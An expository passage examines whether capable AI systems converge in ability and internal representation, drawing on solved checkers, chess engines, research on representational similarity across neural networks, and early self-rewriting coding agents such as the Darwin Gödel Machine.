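The team worked backward from the end of the game, computing the value of every position with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten. This gave them a database of 39 trillion positions. Other programs searched forward from the start of the game until they reached positions in the database. Checkers players must capture when they can, so the number of pieces falls quickly.

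The team could skip most positions in the proof, because showing that a player can avoid defeat takes only one adequate reply to each of the opponent's moves. For example, if Black opens by moving a piece from square 9 to square 13, White has seven replies. One of them leads to a draw, and Black can at least draw after each of the others, so best play after this opening ends in a draw. For each of Black's six other openings, the team only had to find one White reply that stops Black from winning. The forward search examined roughly 10¹⁴ positions, about one in five million of the total.

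The result is a strategy, for either colour, that never loses, so no player can do better than a draw against it. People may have come close to this limit long before anyone proved what it was. The greatest human player, Marion Tinsley, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991.

A player who never loses may still be bad at winning. The proof does not always show how to exploit an opponent's losing mistake. Two programs that never lose would draw every game against each other, but they could win different numbers of games against ordinary players. So even in a solved game, whether two players have the same ability depends on the opponents used to compare them.

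### How close chess engines are to perfect play

Chess also has an optimal strategy, but nobody can compute it. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that chess has between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions. The developers of Stockfish, the most successful chess program, report that it can search over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. Suppose chess has only 10⁴⁰ positions and a proof requires examining only one in five million, as in checkers. At Stockfish's speed, the search would still take about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ years, or nine million times the age of the universe. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build an optimal chess player, but probably not an optimal Go player.

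Nobody can directly measure how far a chess engine is from perfection, but draw rates give a clue. Most experts believe that perfect chess is a draw. If they are right, draws should become more common as players improve, and they do. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) gives draw rates of up to 65–75% for elite human players and 95% for top engines. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) finds the same pattern in correspondence chess, where the odds of a draw rise with the players' average strength. This evidence is only suggestive, because two engines with the same blind spot would be unable to exploit each other's mistakes and would also draw.

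Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A 400-point lead therefore gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and a 200-point lead gives about 0.76. *Giraffe* (2015) notes that ratings are comparable only within one pool of players. Engines play too few rated games against people for anyone to know exactly how large their lead is.

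Draws limit how large a rating lead can be. Suppose an engine playing from the normal starting position draws 95% of its games against a perfect player and loses the rest. The perfect player would score 0.475 + 0.05 = 0.525 points per game, a lead of only 17 Elo points.

Yet engines are still gaining more than that with each major release. Stockfish 19, which NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates to 5 September 2026, is up to 44 points stronger than Stockfish 18. That version was up to 46 points stronger than Stockfish 17. Gains this large can appear only in games with fewer draws. To reduce draws, organisers of engine tournaments have for years had to use openings that favour one side, with the engines taking turns to play that side, as the African Chess Confederation explains in a report on one such event.

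In the 2026 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the best-known of these tournaments, only 36 of the 100 games ended in a draw. The engines may therefore play almost perfectly from the normal starting position and still have plenty of room to improve from difficult ones.

### Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero

The two most successful engines of recent years have very different designs, so they are a good test of whether equal ability requires the same design.

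Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which stops examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than an alternative. If each position has 30 possible moves, looking ten moves ahead would mean examining about 6 × 10¹⁴ positions. In the best case, alpha-beta search examines only about the square root of that number, or 24 million. A small neural network evaluates the positions the search reaches, and it has to be very fast because there are so many.

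Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source engine that volunteers built using the methods of DeepMind's AlphaZero. It spends far more computation on each position than Stockfish does. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024), its BT4 network has 191 million parameters and performs about 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per position. Running BT4 on as many positions per second as Stockfish examines would take nearly 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.

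Leela's network assigns a probability to each legal move and predicts the result of the game. As *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes, these outputs guide a Monte Carlo tree search. The search visits a move more often if the network gives it a higher probability or predicts better results from the positions it leads to, and the engine plays the move with the most visits. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that the Leela network BT4 plays at grandmaster level even without search, picking moves from its own probabilities.

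Stockfish is slightly stronger than Leela. They met in six consecutive TCEC finals between 2022 and 2025, and Leela scored between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100 in each, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Leela scored 42.5 in the 2025 final, a gap of about 53 Elo points. It lost one game in that final by running out of time in a drawn position, which *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) attributes to a probable bug.

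In 2026, a newcomer called Reckless took Leela's place in the final and lost 59–41. A participant in the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026) noted that Leela had scored 50% against Stockfish earlier that season, though another replied that there were too few games for the result to count. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leela's current type of network made it more than 100 Elo points stronger and led to tournament victories over Stockfish.

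Hardware complicates the comparison. Stockfish runs on ordinary processors, while Leela needs graphics chips to run its network quickly. There is no neutral way to decide how many graphics chips equal one processor, and giving Leela more of them would presumably raise its score. The two engines are roughly equal on the machines that organisers give them, but they might not be with equal resources.

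Some parts of Stockfish's and Leela's designs have grown more alike. Stockfish once evaluated positions with hand-written formulas, but its developers removed the last of them in Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024. Starting with Stockfish 14 in 2021, they also trained its network partly on billions of positions that Leela had evaluated. For Stockfish 19 they used hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a Leela network.

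This convergence came from sharing. Both projects publish their work, so Stockfish's developers could use Leela's evaluations directly instead of arriving at them independently. Developers of engines similar to Stockfish also copy one another. According to the forum thread *New engine releases & news H1 2026* (2026), the engine PlentyChess introduced a network design that accounts for which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish, Reckless and others then adopted it. Like the two compiler teams with one source text, these projects share material that isolated systems would not have.

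The engines still differ in how they search, how large their networks are and what hardware they need. Their networks have become less alike, because Leela replaced the kind that AlphaZero used with a transformer, the type behind most language models, while Stockfish kept its network small.

Chess programs can therefore be nearly equal in ability with different designs, even after years of competition at one task. The two designs might not end up exactly equal, though, because each may have its own limit below perfect play, and nobody knows which limit is higher.

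### Improvement by self-play

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without any human games to study. Leela's training follows the same method:

1. A network with random weights assigns probabilities to moves and predicts results, both very badly at first.
2. The program plays against itself. Before each move it uses a search to look ahead, so it usually chooses better moves than the network would on its own.
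3. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search preferred and the results of the games.
4. The improved network guides the next round of searches, and the process repeats.

The program improves because the search corrects the network. It reaches a fixed point when the search no longer improves the network. A perfect player would be a fixed point, but so would a weaker player whose network cannot represent what the search finds.

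Leela's history suggests that the design of its older networks, rather than a limit on how well chess can be played, held them back. Like AlphaZero's, those networks pass information only between neighbouring squares, so information about a piece in one corner of the board needs at least seven steps to reach the opposite corner. A transformer can connect any two squares directly. When the Leela team compared its best networks of each kind without search, the transformer was 270 Elo points stronger, although it had slightly fewer parameters and needed about 40% less computation.

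The newer network, BT4, may also have reached a fixed point. *Lc0 Status Update*, a status report reposted by Jung (2026), describes experiments in which the team put BT4 back into self-play training, sometimes after resetting parts of it. Each time, it ended at about its previous strength. This looks like a small case of convergence in level, in which altered versions of one network return to the same ability. But there were only a few experiments, and the report doesn't cover whether the weights also became similar. A different network design or training method might still produce a stronger network.

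AlphaZero's lead over other designs did not last. It beat Stockfish in a match, but two years later Stockfish 11's developers estimated that it was 150 Elo points stronger than the version that had lost. A 150-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 0.70.

In Go, the gap between the best human play and perfect play turned out to be large. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in 2016. A year later AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing itself, beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none. If AlphaGo had been close to perfect, nothing could have beaten it by that margin. KataGo, an open-source successor, was still getting stronger in 2026.

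Even Go programs that beat every professional misplay some positions, and researchers have found some that a competent human would handle correctly. This is probably because such positions rarely come up in self-play, so the network has little chance to learn from them. A program's rating reflects its results against its usual opponents, so it is a poor guide to how the program would do in positions those opponents never reach.

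### How the choice of scale changes the curve

Whether progress in a game appears to slow depends on how strength is measured. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. On that measure, the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds of one beating the other, and a gain of 400 Elo points means a tenfold increase in strength.

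Stockfish gained about 80 Elo points a year in the five years to 2021. That progress is linear on the Elo scale but exponential on the scale of strengths, where it amounts to growth of about 58% a year, or a factor of ten over the five years.

In a more dramatic example, Hutter supposes that a perfect chess program has an intelligence of I = 1 and that the best program available at time t has an intelligence of I = t, so progress is steady until it stops at 1. On the scale 1/(1 − I), the same programs score 2 when t is 0.5, 10 when t is 0.9 and 1,000 when t is 0.999. The score goes to infinity as t approaches 1, so steady progress towards a ceiling looks like an explosion.

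In Ord's practical version of this example, an engineer might measure a system by the percentage of tasks it gets right or by its average time between failures. If every task takes the same time and I is the share of tasks the system gets right, it fails on average once every 1/(1 − I) tasks, which is Hutter's formula again. The table compares the two measures with the Elo lead of a player whose average score against a fixed opponent is I.

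| Share right, or average score | Tasks per failure | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 382 |
| 99% | 100 | 798 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 100% | No failures | No finite value |

If a system cuts its failure rate to a tenth every year, the first column flattens out, the second grows exponentially and the third rises in almost a straight line. In checkers, though, even a perfect player's Elo lead would be finite, because an opponent that moves at random has a tiny chance of finding the moves that draw, which keeps the perfect player's expected score below 100%.

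Hutter considers the original scale more natural for chess, because a program that scores 0.001 higher is only slightly more intelligent. But he also suggests that a tiny advantage might decide which of two highly intelligent agents survives, as a split second can decide a race. The right scale therefore depends on the consequences of a difference in ability.

Rescaling scores without changing their order can't change which of two systems is better or make equal systems unequal, but it can change how close two unequal systems look. Systems that get 99.9% and 99.99% of tasks right appear to have converged when measured by success rate, but the second completes about ten times as many tasks between failures. Anyone who reports that two systems have almost the same ability therefore has to say on which scale, and why that scale matters.

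### Why games are unusually simple

The ceiling on skill in a game depends on its fixed rules. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess*, for example, considers counting repeated positions as a loss for White instead of a draw. Some perfect strategies for ordinary chess could then lose, and engines would have to learn again. Outside games, which actions succeed changes all the time, often because other people and systems adapt. Hutter adds that the real world is vastly richer than chess, perhaps without limit, so its scale of intelligence may have no upper end.

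Players of a game also share a goal. Stockfish and Leela are both built to win at chess, so it makes sense to ask which is better. Systems that do different jobs don't share a measure of success.

Finally, games give fast, exact feedback. A program can play millions of games against itself, and the rules determine the result of each one. A simulated game of chess is the same as a real one, but a simulated patient is only as accurate as the medical knowledge behind it. A system that designs medicines therefore cannot learn everything it needs from simulation alone. It has to wait for trials on real patients, which take years and can still give the wrong answer.

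## How alike trained neural networks become

Stockfish and Leela are nearly equal in strength but differ in design, and neither fact shows whether their networks have learned similar things about chess. Researchers can look for such similarities between two trained neural networks by giving both the same inputs, recording the internal activity each input produces, and checking whether the networks organise the inputs in the same way.

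In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the best-known claim about how alike trained networks become. They proposed that networks represent the world more similarly as they become more capable, whatever their architecture, training task or kind of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and networks trained on either recover the same statistical model of the reality behind them. If the hypothesis is right, self-improving systems could come to share much of their knowledge even if their code never matched.

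### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that every extra task rules out some representations. A network that only has to tell day from night can rely on average brightness, but one that must also recognise animals, read road signs and judge distances has far fewer options. The second is that two small networks may be unable to form the best representation and end up with different approximations, while two large ones can both reach it. The third is that training favours simple solutions. Huh and colleagues expect this preference to be stronger in larger networks, which would stop them from fitting the same data in different and needlessly complicated ways.

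The preference for simplicity resembles Yampolskiy's rule of taking the shortest program, but it acts during training, so it doesn't require proof that a network has found the simplest solution. It has a similar weakness, because a solution's simplicity depends on the network's architecture and training method, much as a program's length depends on the reference machine. Like Yampolskiy, Huh and colleagues make an exception for specialized systems. A network that predicts the shapes of proteins may share little with one that keeps a car in its lane.

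In an idealised world, Huh and colleagues can prove convergence. This world is a series of separate events, and every sensor records each event without losing anything. A network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together from observations picked at random. With enough data, the similarity it assigns to observations a and b is, apart from a constant,

log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

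Suppose cats and sofas each appear in 10% of scenes, and appear together in 4%. By chance they would appear together in 1%, so their similarity is the log of 4% divided by 1%, or about 1.39. If pictures and text both recorded everything in the scenes, they would contain the same frequencies, so networks trained on either would arrive at the same similarities.

Real sensors lose information. A caption omits most of a photograph, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example Huh and colleagues use. They suggest that networks can align only to the extent that their data contain the same information.

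### Counting shared neighbours

Each layer of a network represents an input as a list of numbers, one for each neuron. Comparing two networks' lists number by number is of little use because the order of the neurons is arbitrary. A layer of 1,000 neurons can be arranged, along with its connections, in about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ orders without changing the network's output. Two networks could therefore represent every input in the same way and still have different weights.

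Huh and colleagues instead compared which inputs each network places close together. To calculate their measure, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, they find the k nearest neighbours of each input in each network, count how many neighbours the two networks have in common, divide by k and average over all inputs. In the following example, k is 1 and two networks, A and B, represent each of five photographs by a single number.

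| Photograph | Number in A | Nearest in A | Number in B | Nearest in B | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0 | Dog | 30 | Cat | No |
| Dog | 1 | Wolf | 0 | Cat | No |
| Cat | 3 | Dog | 10 | Dog | Yes |
| Taxi | 10 | Bus | 75 | Bus | Yes |
| Bus | 14 | Taxi | 70 | Taxi | Yes |

The nearest neighbor is the same in both networks for three of the five photographs, so the overlap is 0.6. For n inputs, the overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1), which is 0.25 here. The measure ignores distances, so it does not reflect that the cat and dog are half as far apart as the taxi and bus in A but twice as far apart in B.

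Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more alike than the weak ones. They then compared image networks, which saw 1,024 images from Wikipedia, with language models, which read the captions. They scored each pair of networks by the average fraction of ten nearest neighbours that an image and its caption had in common. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance alone would give about 0.1 shared neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment. The strongest language model in their study was Llama 3 70B, which is far behind the models of 2026.

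### Correcting for chance

Neighbour overlap is a local measure, because it uses only the inputs closest to each other. A common global measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), tabulates the similarities between all pairs of inputs in each network, subtracts the averages and compares the two tables. The score is 1 if the tables match apart from their scale.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can get higher CKA scores by chance. A layer with very many neurons can give almost every input its own direction, so each input resembles itself far more than it resembles any other. This is true in any such network, so the two tables look alike even if the networks have nothing else in common. Depth inflates the scores further, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report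 the best match. For two networks with 30 layers each, that is the highest of 900 scores.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the images and repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of the best match. Let c be a score that only about 5% of the shuffled runs exceed. An original score s then becomes

(s − c) / (1 − c),

or zero if s is below c. A score of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.17 if c is 0.4.

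They applied this to 204 pairs of one image network and one language model. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but they find little evidence of convergence on distances or on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

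In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison changes two things at once, because CKA is global and depends on distances. They used a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. In the example, A's tree links wolf to dog, dog to cat, cat to taxi and taxi to bus. B's tree links dog to cat, cat to wolf, wolf to bus and bus to taxi. The trees share two of their four links, so the overlap is 0.5.

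On 204 such pairs, tree overlap generally rose with model size, even after Gröger and colleagues' correction. You and colleagues then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the networks. At a setting where a 1% difference cuts a link's weight to 37%, the score fell to less than 6% of its original value. A stricter measure will give lower scores, but the rise with model size also flattened, which suggests that networks converge much less on distances than on the links themselves.

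Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute both interpretations. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and such links made up about 88% of those that the image networks and language models shared, so tree overlap is mostly nearest-neighbour overlap. Both shared links in the example also join an input to its nearest neighbour. The other shared links, which join separate groups of inputs, were more common than chance in at least 93% of pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they increase with model size.

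Shi and colleagues also argue that the correction can remove a global trend. The chance level for neighbour overlap is the same in every layer, but for CKA it is roughly the number of directions in which the representations vary, divided by the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.1 for 100 directions and 0.5 for 500. If the chance level grows faster than the score as models get larger, the correction can turn a rise into a fall. In the LLaMA family, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. In the Pythia family, where the score grew faster than the chance level, it lowered the correlation only from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues compared layers fixed in advance, the correction did not reverse the trend in any of four families.

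So it is still unclear whether global alignment grows. Shi and colleagues had only three LLaMA models, and chance could easily produce such correlations in so small a sample. They also had not predicted that correcting each pair of layers before choosing the best match would reverse the LLaMA trend too, so their explanation is incomplete. Even neighbour overlap depends on how researchers prepare the data. In the middle layers of the BLOOMZ family, its correlation with model size was 0.84 with Huh and colleagues' method of scaling the activity and −0.92 with a simpler method.

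To decide between Gröger and Shi, researchers would have to choose the layers and the scaling in advance, use a version of CKA with a chance level of zero, and test many more model sizes. To test You and colleagues' claim, they would have to check whether the links between groups match more often in larger models.

### Larger collections of images

The nearest of 1,023 other images may not be very similar, so two networks can have the same nearest neighbour just because the collection contains no closer match. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million images with captions and kept k at 10. The overlap between an image network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger collection, an image network might match a photograph of a car to one of another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the photograph's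 caption to one about the same make of car. Pairs of image networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so enlarging the collection does not remove overlap in general.

Shi and colleagues reply that an input's ten nearest neighbors among 15 million are much closer to it than its ten nearest among 1,024, so the larger test requires agreement on finer distinctions. Koepke and colleagues found stable overlap when the number of neighbors compared, k, grew in proportion to the collection. Both sets of results are consistent with the view that image networks and language models share broad categories but not the finer order within them, so the two teams disagree less than they seem to. This falls well short of one shared representation, which would match at every scale.

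Short captions explain only part of the difference. Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words, but alignment stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. On a measure that compares the order of all distances, agreement between image networks and language models was only 51–58% of the agreement among image networks. Language models from six different families were much more alike, ordering the captions within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94–0.98.

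Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the 2024 trend had continued. They tested 55 language models and focused on those that beat Llama 3 70B on at least one benchmark. When capability was measured by reasoning and knowledge, these newer models' alignment with image networks levelled off. On two tests closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued. The image networks in this comparison did not improve along with the language models, so better image networks might still raise the alignment scores.

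### Traces of the starting point

Two networks can give the same outputs from different representations. Suppose one represents an input as (3, 1) and multiplies these numbers by 2 and 4, which gives 6 + 4 = 10. Another represents the same input as (30, 0.1), multiplies by 0.2 and 40, and also gets 10. If the second network's first number is always ten times the first network's, and its second number always a tenth, their outputs never differ, so both fit any data equally well.

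Shi and colleagues studied this problem in linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and reconstruct it. They proved that a network's random starting weights can permanently affect its representation. In their experiment, none of 48 pairs of runs with plain training agreed closely on neighbours or distances, however many examples they were trained on. With weight decay, a standard method that shrinks the weights throughout training, pairs agreed reliably from about 4,000 examples. Weight decay acts here as a tie-breaking rule, which Yampolskiy's systems would have to share, among other things, to find the same program.

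The theory held only partly for more complex image networks. Contrary to Shi and colleagues' prediction, all 96 pairs trained on 250,000 images matched on neighbours even without weight decay. But all 64 pairs whose two networks had different training objectives differed even on neighbours after training on 500,000 images.

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that architecture can also affect how similar networks become. The researchers trained networks to predict what would happen next in simulated tasks such as crossing a maze or moving a rope. These predictors all had the same design, but each received its input from a different image network that had already been trained. The predictors that used transformers generally grew more alike during training, even though the transformers had been trained on very different objectives. The one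 that used a ResNet, an older design that processes images in small patches, remained different from the others.

In the maze, the ResNet version succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than three of the transformer versions, yet its representations were still the least similar. Networks could therefore succeed about equally often without sharing the same representation, although longer training might have closed the gap. The ResNet version performed badly on most tasks, and those results would fit the idea that only capable networks converge.

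### Similar representations and different reasoning

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. For each model, Usama and Chang located the layer at which its activity first indicated whether the answer would be right. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 up to that point and 0.274 beyond it. They conclude that the models take in a problem in similar ways but produce their answers differently.

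The models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). If models converged because they were representing reality more accurately, we would expect them to be more alike on the problems they solved. Mathematics did follow that pattern, with similarity scores of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways. If so, this is an example of Huh and colleagues' point that demanding tasks have fewer solutions.

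Usama and Chang also tested whether models use the information they share. A simple classifier trained on one model's activity predicted with 66% accuracy whether another model would be right, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the activity that the classifier relied on changed 1.5% to 5.5% of the answers.

These results are weaker evidence about reasoning than the title suggests. The scores don't include Gröger and colleagues' correction, and networks with random weights scored 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Much of the early similarity may therefore come from architecture rather than learning. The later differences may partly come from vocabulary, because the models divide text into different units and the last layers help predict the next unit. A more direct test would transfer an intermediate result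 from one model to another and check whether the second could finish the problem.

### What a capable agent must know

A theorem gives another reason to expect convergence. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. This model gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the agent's action.

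The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and rules that never change, and that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. It also assumes that the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Finally, it assumes that the agent accepts any goal of up to n steps, and that its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

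The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose that pulling a lever lights a lamp with probability p. Someone offers the agent two ways to succeed in n pulls: either the lamp lights at most r times, or it lights more than r times. The agent must commit to one of them before it starts. If p is 0.7 and n is 100, a perfect agent bets on "more than r" while r is low and switches when r is about 70. The switching point therefore reveals p. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, but the error in the estimate of p is at most

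√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07 for goals of 100 steps and 0.02 for goals of 1,000.

Two agents that meet these conditions in the same environment must therefore contain nearly the same predictions about it, even if they came from different seeds. The result does not extend to agents that pursue only one-step goals, and it does not apply directly to the real world, where agents see only part of what is happening and some actions are irreversible.

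Even where the theorem holds, it doesn't establish how an agent stores or uses its model, because the proof relies only on the agent's behavior. A planner with an explicit simulator could pass the test, and so could a neural network with no separate simulator or an enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and history. The table contains the probabilities only in the sense that someone could work them out from its entries. All three agents would share knowledge of the environment, but their architectures would be different.

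### The same answers and the same mistakes

Outputs are easier to compare than reasoning. On 201 of Usama and Chang's 800 problems, at most four of the 14 smaller models were right, and on another 224, at least ten were. If each model had succeeded independently at its own average rate, there would have been only about 60 problems in the first group and 70 in the second. The models clearly tend to fail on the same problems, but very different systems might too, because some problems are harder than others.

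Identical wrong answers are better evidence, because there are usually several ways to be wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, random errors would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but large and accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

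Part of this may come from the tests. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, and some answer keys contain mistakes. Faulty questions account for a larger share of a very accurate model's errors, and another accurate model would give the same "wrong" answers to them.

Tasks without a correct answer avoid that problem. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers formed two main groups, a large one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver. Ability can hardly explain this, because many other metaphors would have been just as good. Shared training text is a more likely cause, perhaps along with similar architectures and training on rivals' outputs.

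### Shared data or shared reality

Shared data could also explain much of the similarity between representations. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similarity alone cannot show what networks represent. If a horse in poor light triggers the same activity in a network as a dog does, that activity might stand for dogs, with the horse as an error, or for anything that looks like a dog in that light. A second network that responds the same way would look perfectly aligned with the first. The evidence therefore also fits the claim that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures, which is weaker than Huh and colleagues' claim.

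In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) propose that networks share a record of which attributes each object has, such as being an animal or having wheels. Two networks with the same record would mostly give an object the same neighbours, but the distances could still differ if one network gave more weight to wheels and the other to size. This would explain Gröger and colleagues' result.

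Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models and text-embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, agree more about common words than about rare ones. The disagreement seems to shrink with the square root of a word's frequency, so four times as many examples would halve it. Statisticians would expect this pattern if both kinds of model were estimating the same thing from limited samples. That thing could be a fact about the world or a habit of the people who wrote the text.

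Some evidence suggests that networks can become similar without training on the same dataset. Huh and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which researchers joined part of a network trained on photographs of objects to part of one trained on photographs of places, and the combination still worked well. But people took both sets of photographs, and probably chose and framed their subjects in similar ways.

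To separate the effect of a shared world from the effect of shared text, researchers would need equally capable networks whose data have no common source, such as recordings by robots in different places and texts from communities that have had little contact. If these networks agreed about how objects fall but not about metaphors for time, the agreement about falling objects would come from the world, and the disagreement about metaphors would show how much of existing networks' agreement about them had come from shared text. Self-improving systems that worked in isolation and generated most of their own data would be in a similar position. They would still have reason to agree about the parts of the world they needed to predict to achieve their goals, but habits inherited from human writing could fade as new data replaced it.

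## Programs that rewrite their own code

Yampolskiy's argument is about programs that edit their own source code, which chess engines and image networks do not do. Self-editing programs were mostly theoretical for decades, but since 2023 researchers have built several that work. Most of them rewrite a language model's scaffold, the ordinary code that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and do not change the model's weights.

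### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It starts with a problem solver, which acts in the world, and a proof searcher. It also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, whatever it knows about its environment, and its utility function. The searcher works through possible rewrites and possible proofs until it can prove that

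utility of switching to this rewrite now > utility of continuing to search.

The machine then switches, even if the rewrite replaces the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber claims that such a machine never gets stuck at a local maximum, because it compares each rewrite with continuing to search, and the value of continuing includes every better rewrite that the searcher would find later. Suppose a machine earns 1 point an hour and finds a rewrite that would earn 1.5 but would delete the searcher to free computing time. The machine can also prove that 20 more hours of searching would give it a rewrite that earns 2. If it has L hours left, switching now earns 1.5L points, and waiting earns 20 + 2(L − 20), or 2L − 20. With 100 hours left, switching earns 150 points and waiting earns 180, so the machine keeps searching. With 30 hours left, switching earns 45 and waiting earns 40, so the machine switches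 and never searches again.

Both decisions are optimal, but they leave two nearly identical machines with different programs. The optimality theorem is relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial proof searcher, and machines that differ in any of these can also end up with different programs. A machine may change its utility function only if the new one is provably better by the standards of the old one, so machines that start with different goals have no general reason to end with the same goal. A machine must also ignore any improvement that it cannot prove from its axioms. In some specially constructed environments, it can never prove that any rewrite helps, so it keeps its first program forever.

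The optimum need not be very intelligent either. Schmidhuber mentions environments that give the most reward for repeating one simple action as fast as possible. In such an environment, the machine may delete most of its software, including the searcher.

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. Outside artificial cases, it is nearly impossible to prove that a change such as a new search tool will improve a coding agent, because the result depends on how a language model responds to the tool. Working systems therefore test changes instead of proving that they will help.

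### From proofs to benchmarks

In 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues built the Self-Taught Optimizer, an early program that rewrites its own code. It begins with a short program, the improver, which prompts a language model for several better versions of a piece of code, scores them and returns the best. The researchers ran the improver on its own source code and judged each new version by how well the code it improved did on a set of tasks. The language model and the scoring stayed fixed. With GPT-4, the improver got better over a few rounds. On a type of logic puzzle not used in its development, the code it produced scored about 75%, compared with about 21% for code from the original improver. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the rewrites made the improver worse. Many of the strategies GPT-4 proposed were textbook search methods, such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, which were presumably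 in its training data.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to a coding agent that edits its own Python code. The first version had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each round starts with a parent agent from an archive. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's failure logs and proposes one general improvement, which the parent writes into a copy of its own code. The copy joins the archive if it can still edit code. On one benchmark, only about half of the copies met this condition.

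The system chooses parents at random, with weights that depend on an agent's test score α and on how many working children it already has, n:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets about 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be the next parent. This gives designs that look mediocre a chance to produce better ones.

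The agents may change their tools, instructions and way of working, but not the language models, the benchmark, the instructions given to o1 or the rule for choosing parents. The main benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and hidden tests check each fix. New agents attempt 10 tasks, then 50 more if they can still edit code. The most promising agents then attempt another 140.

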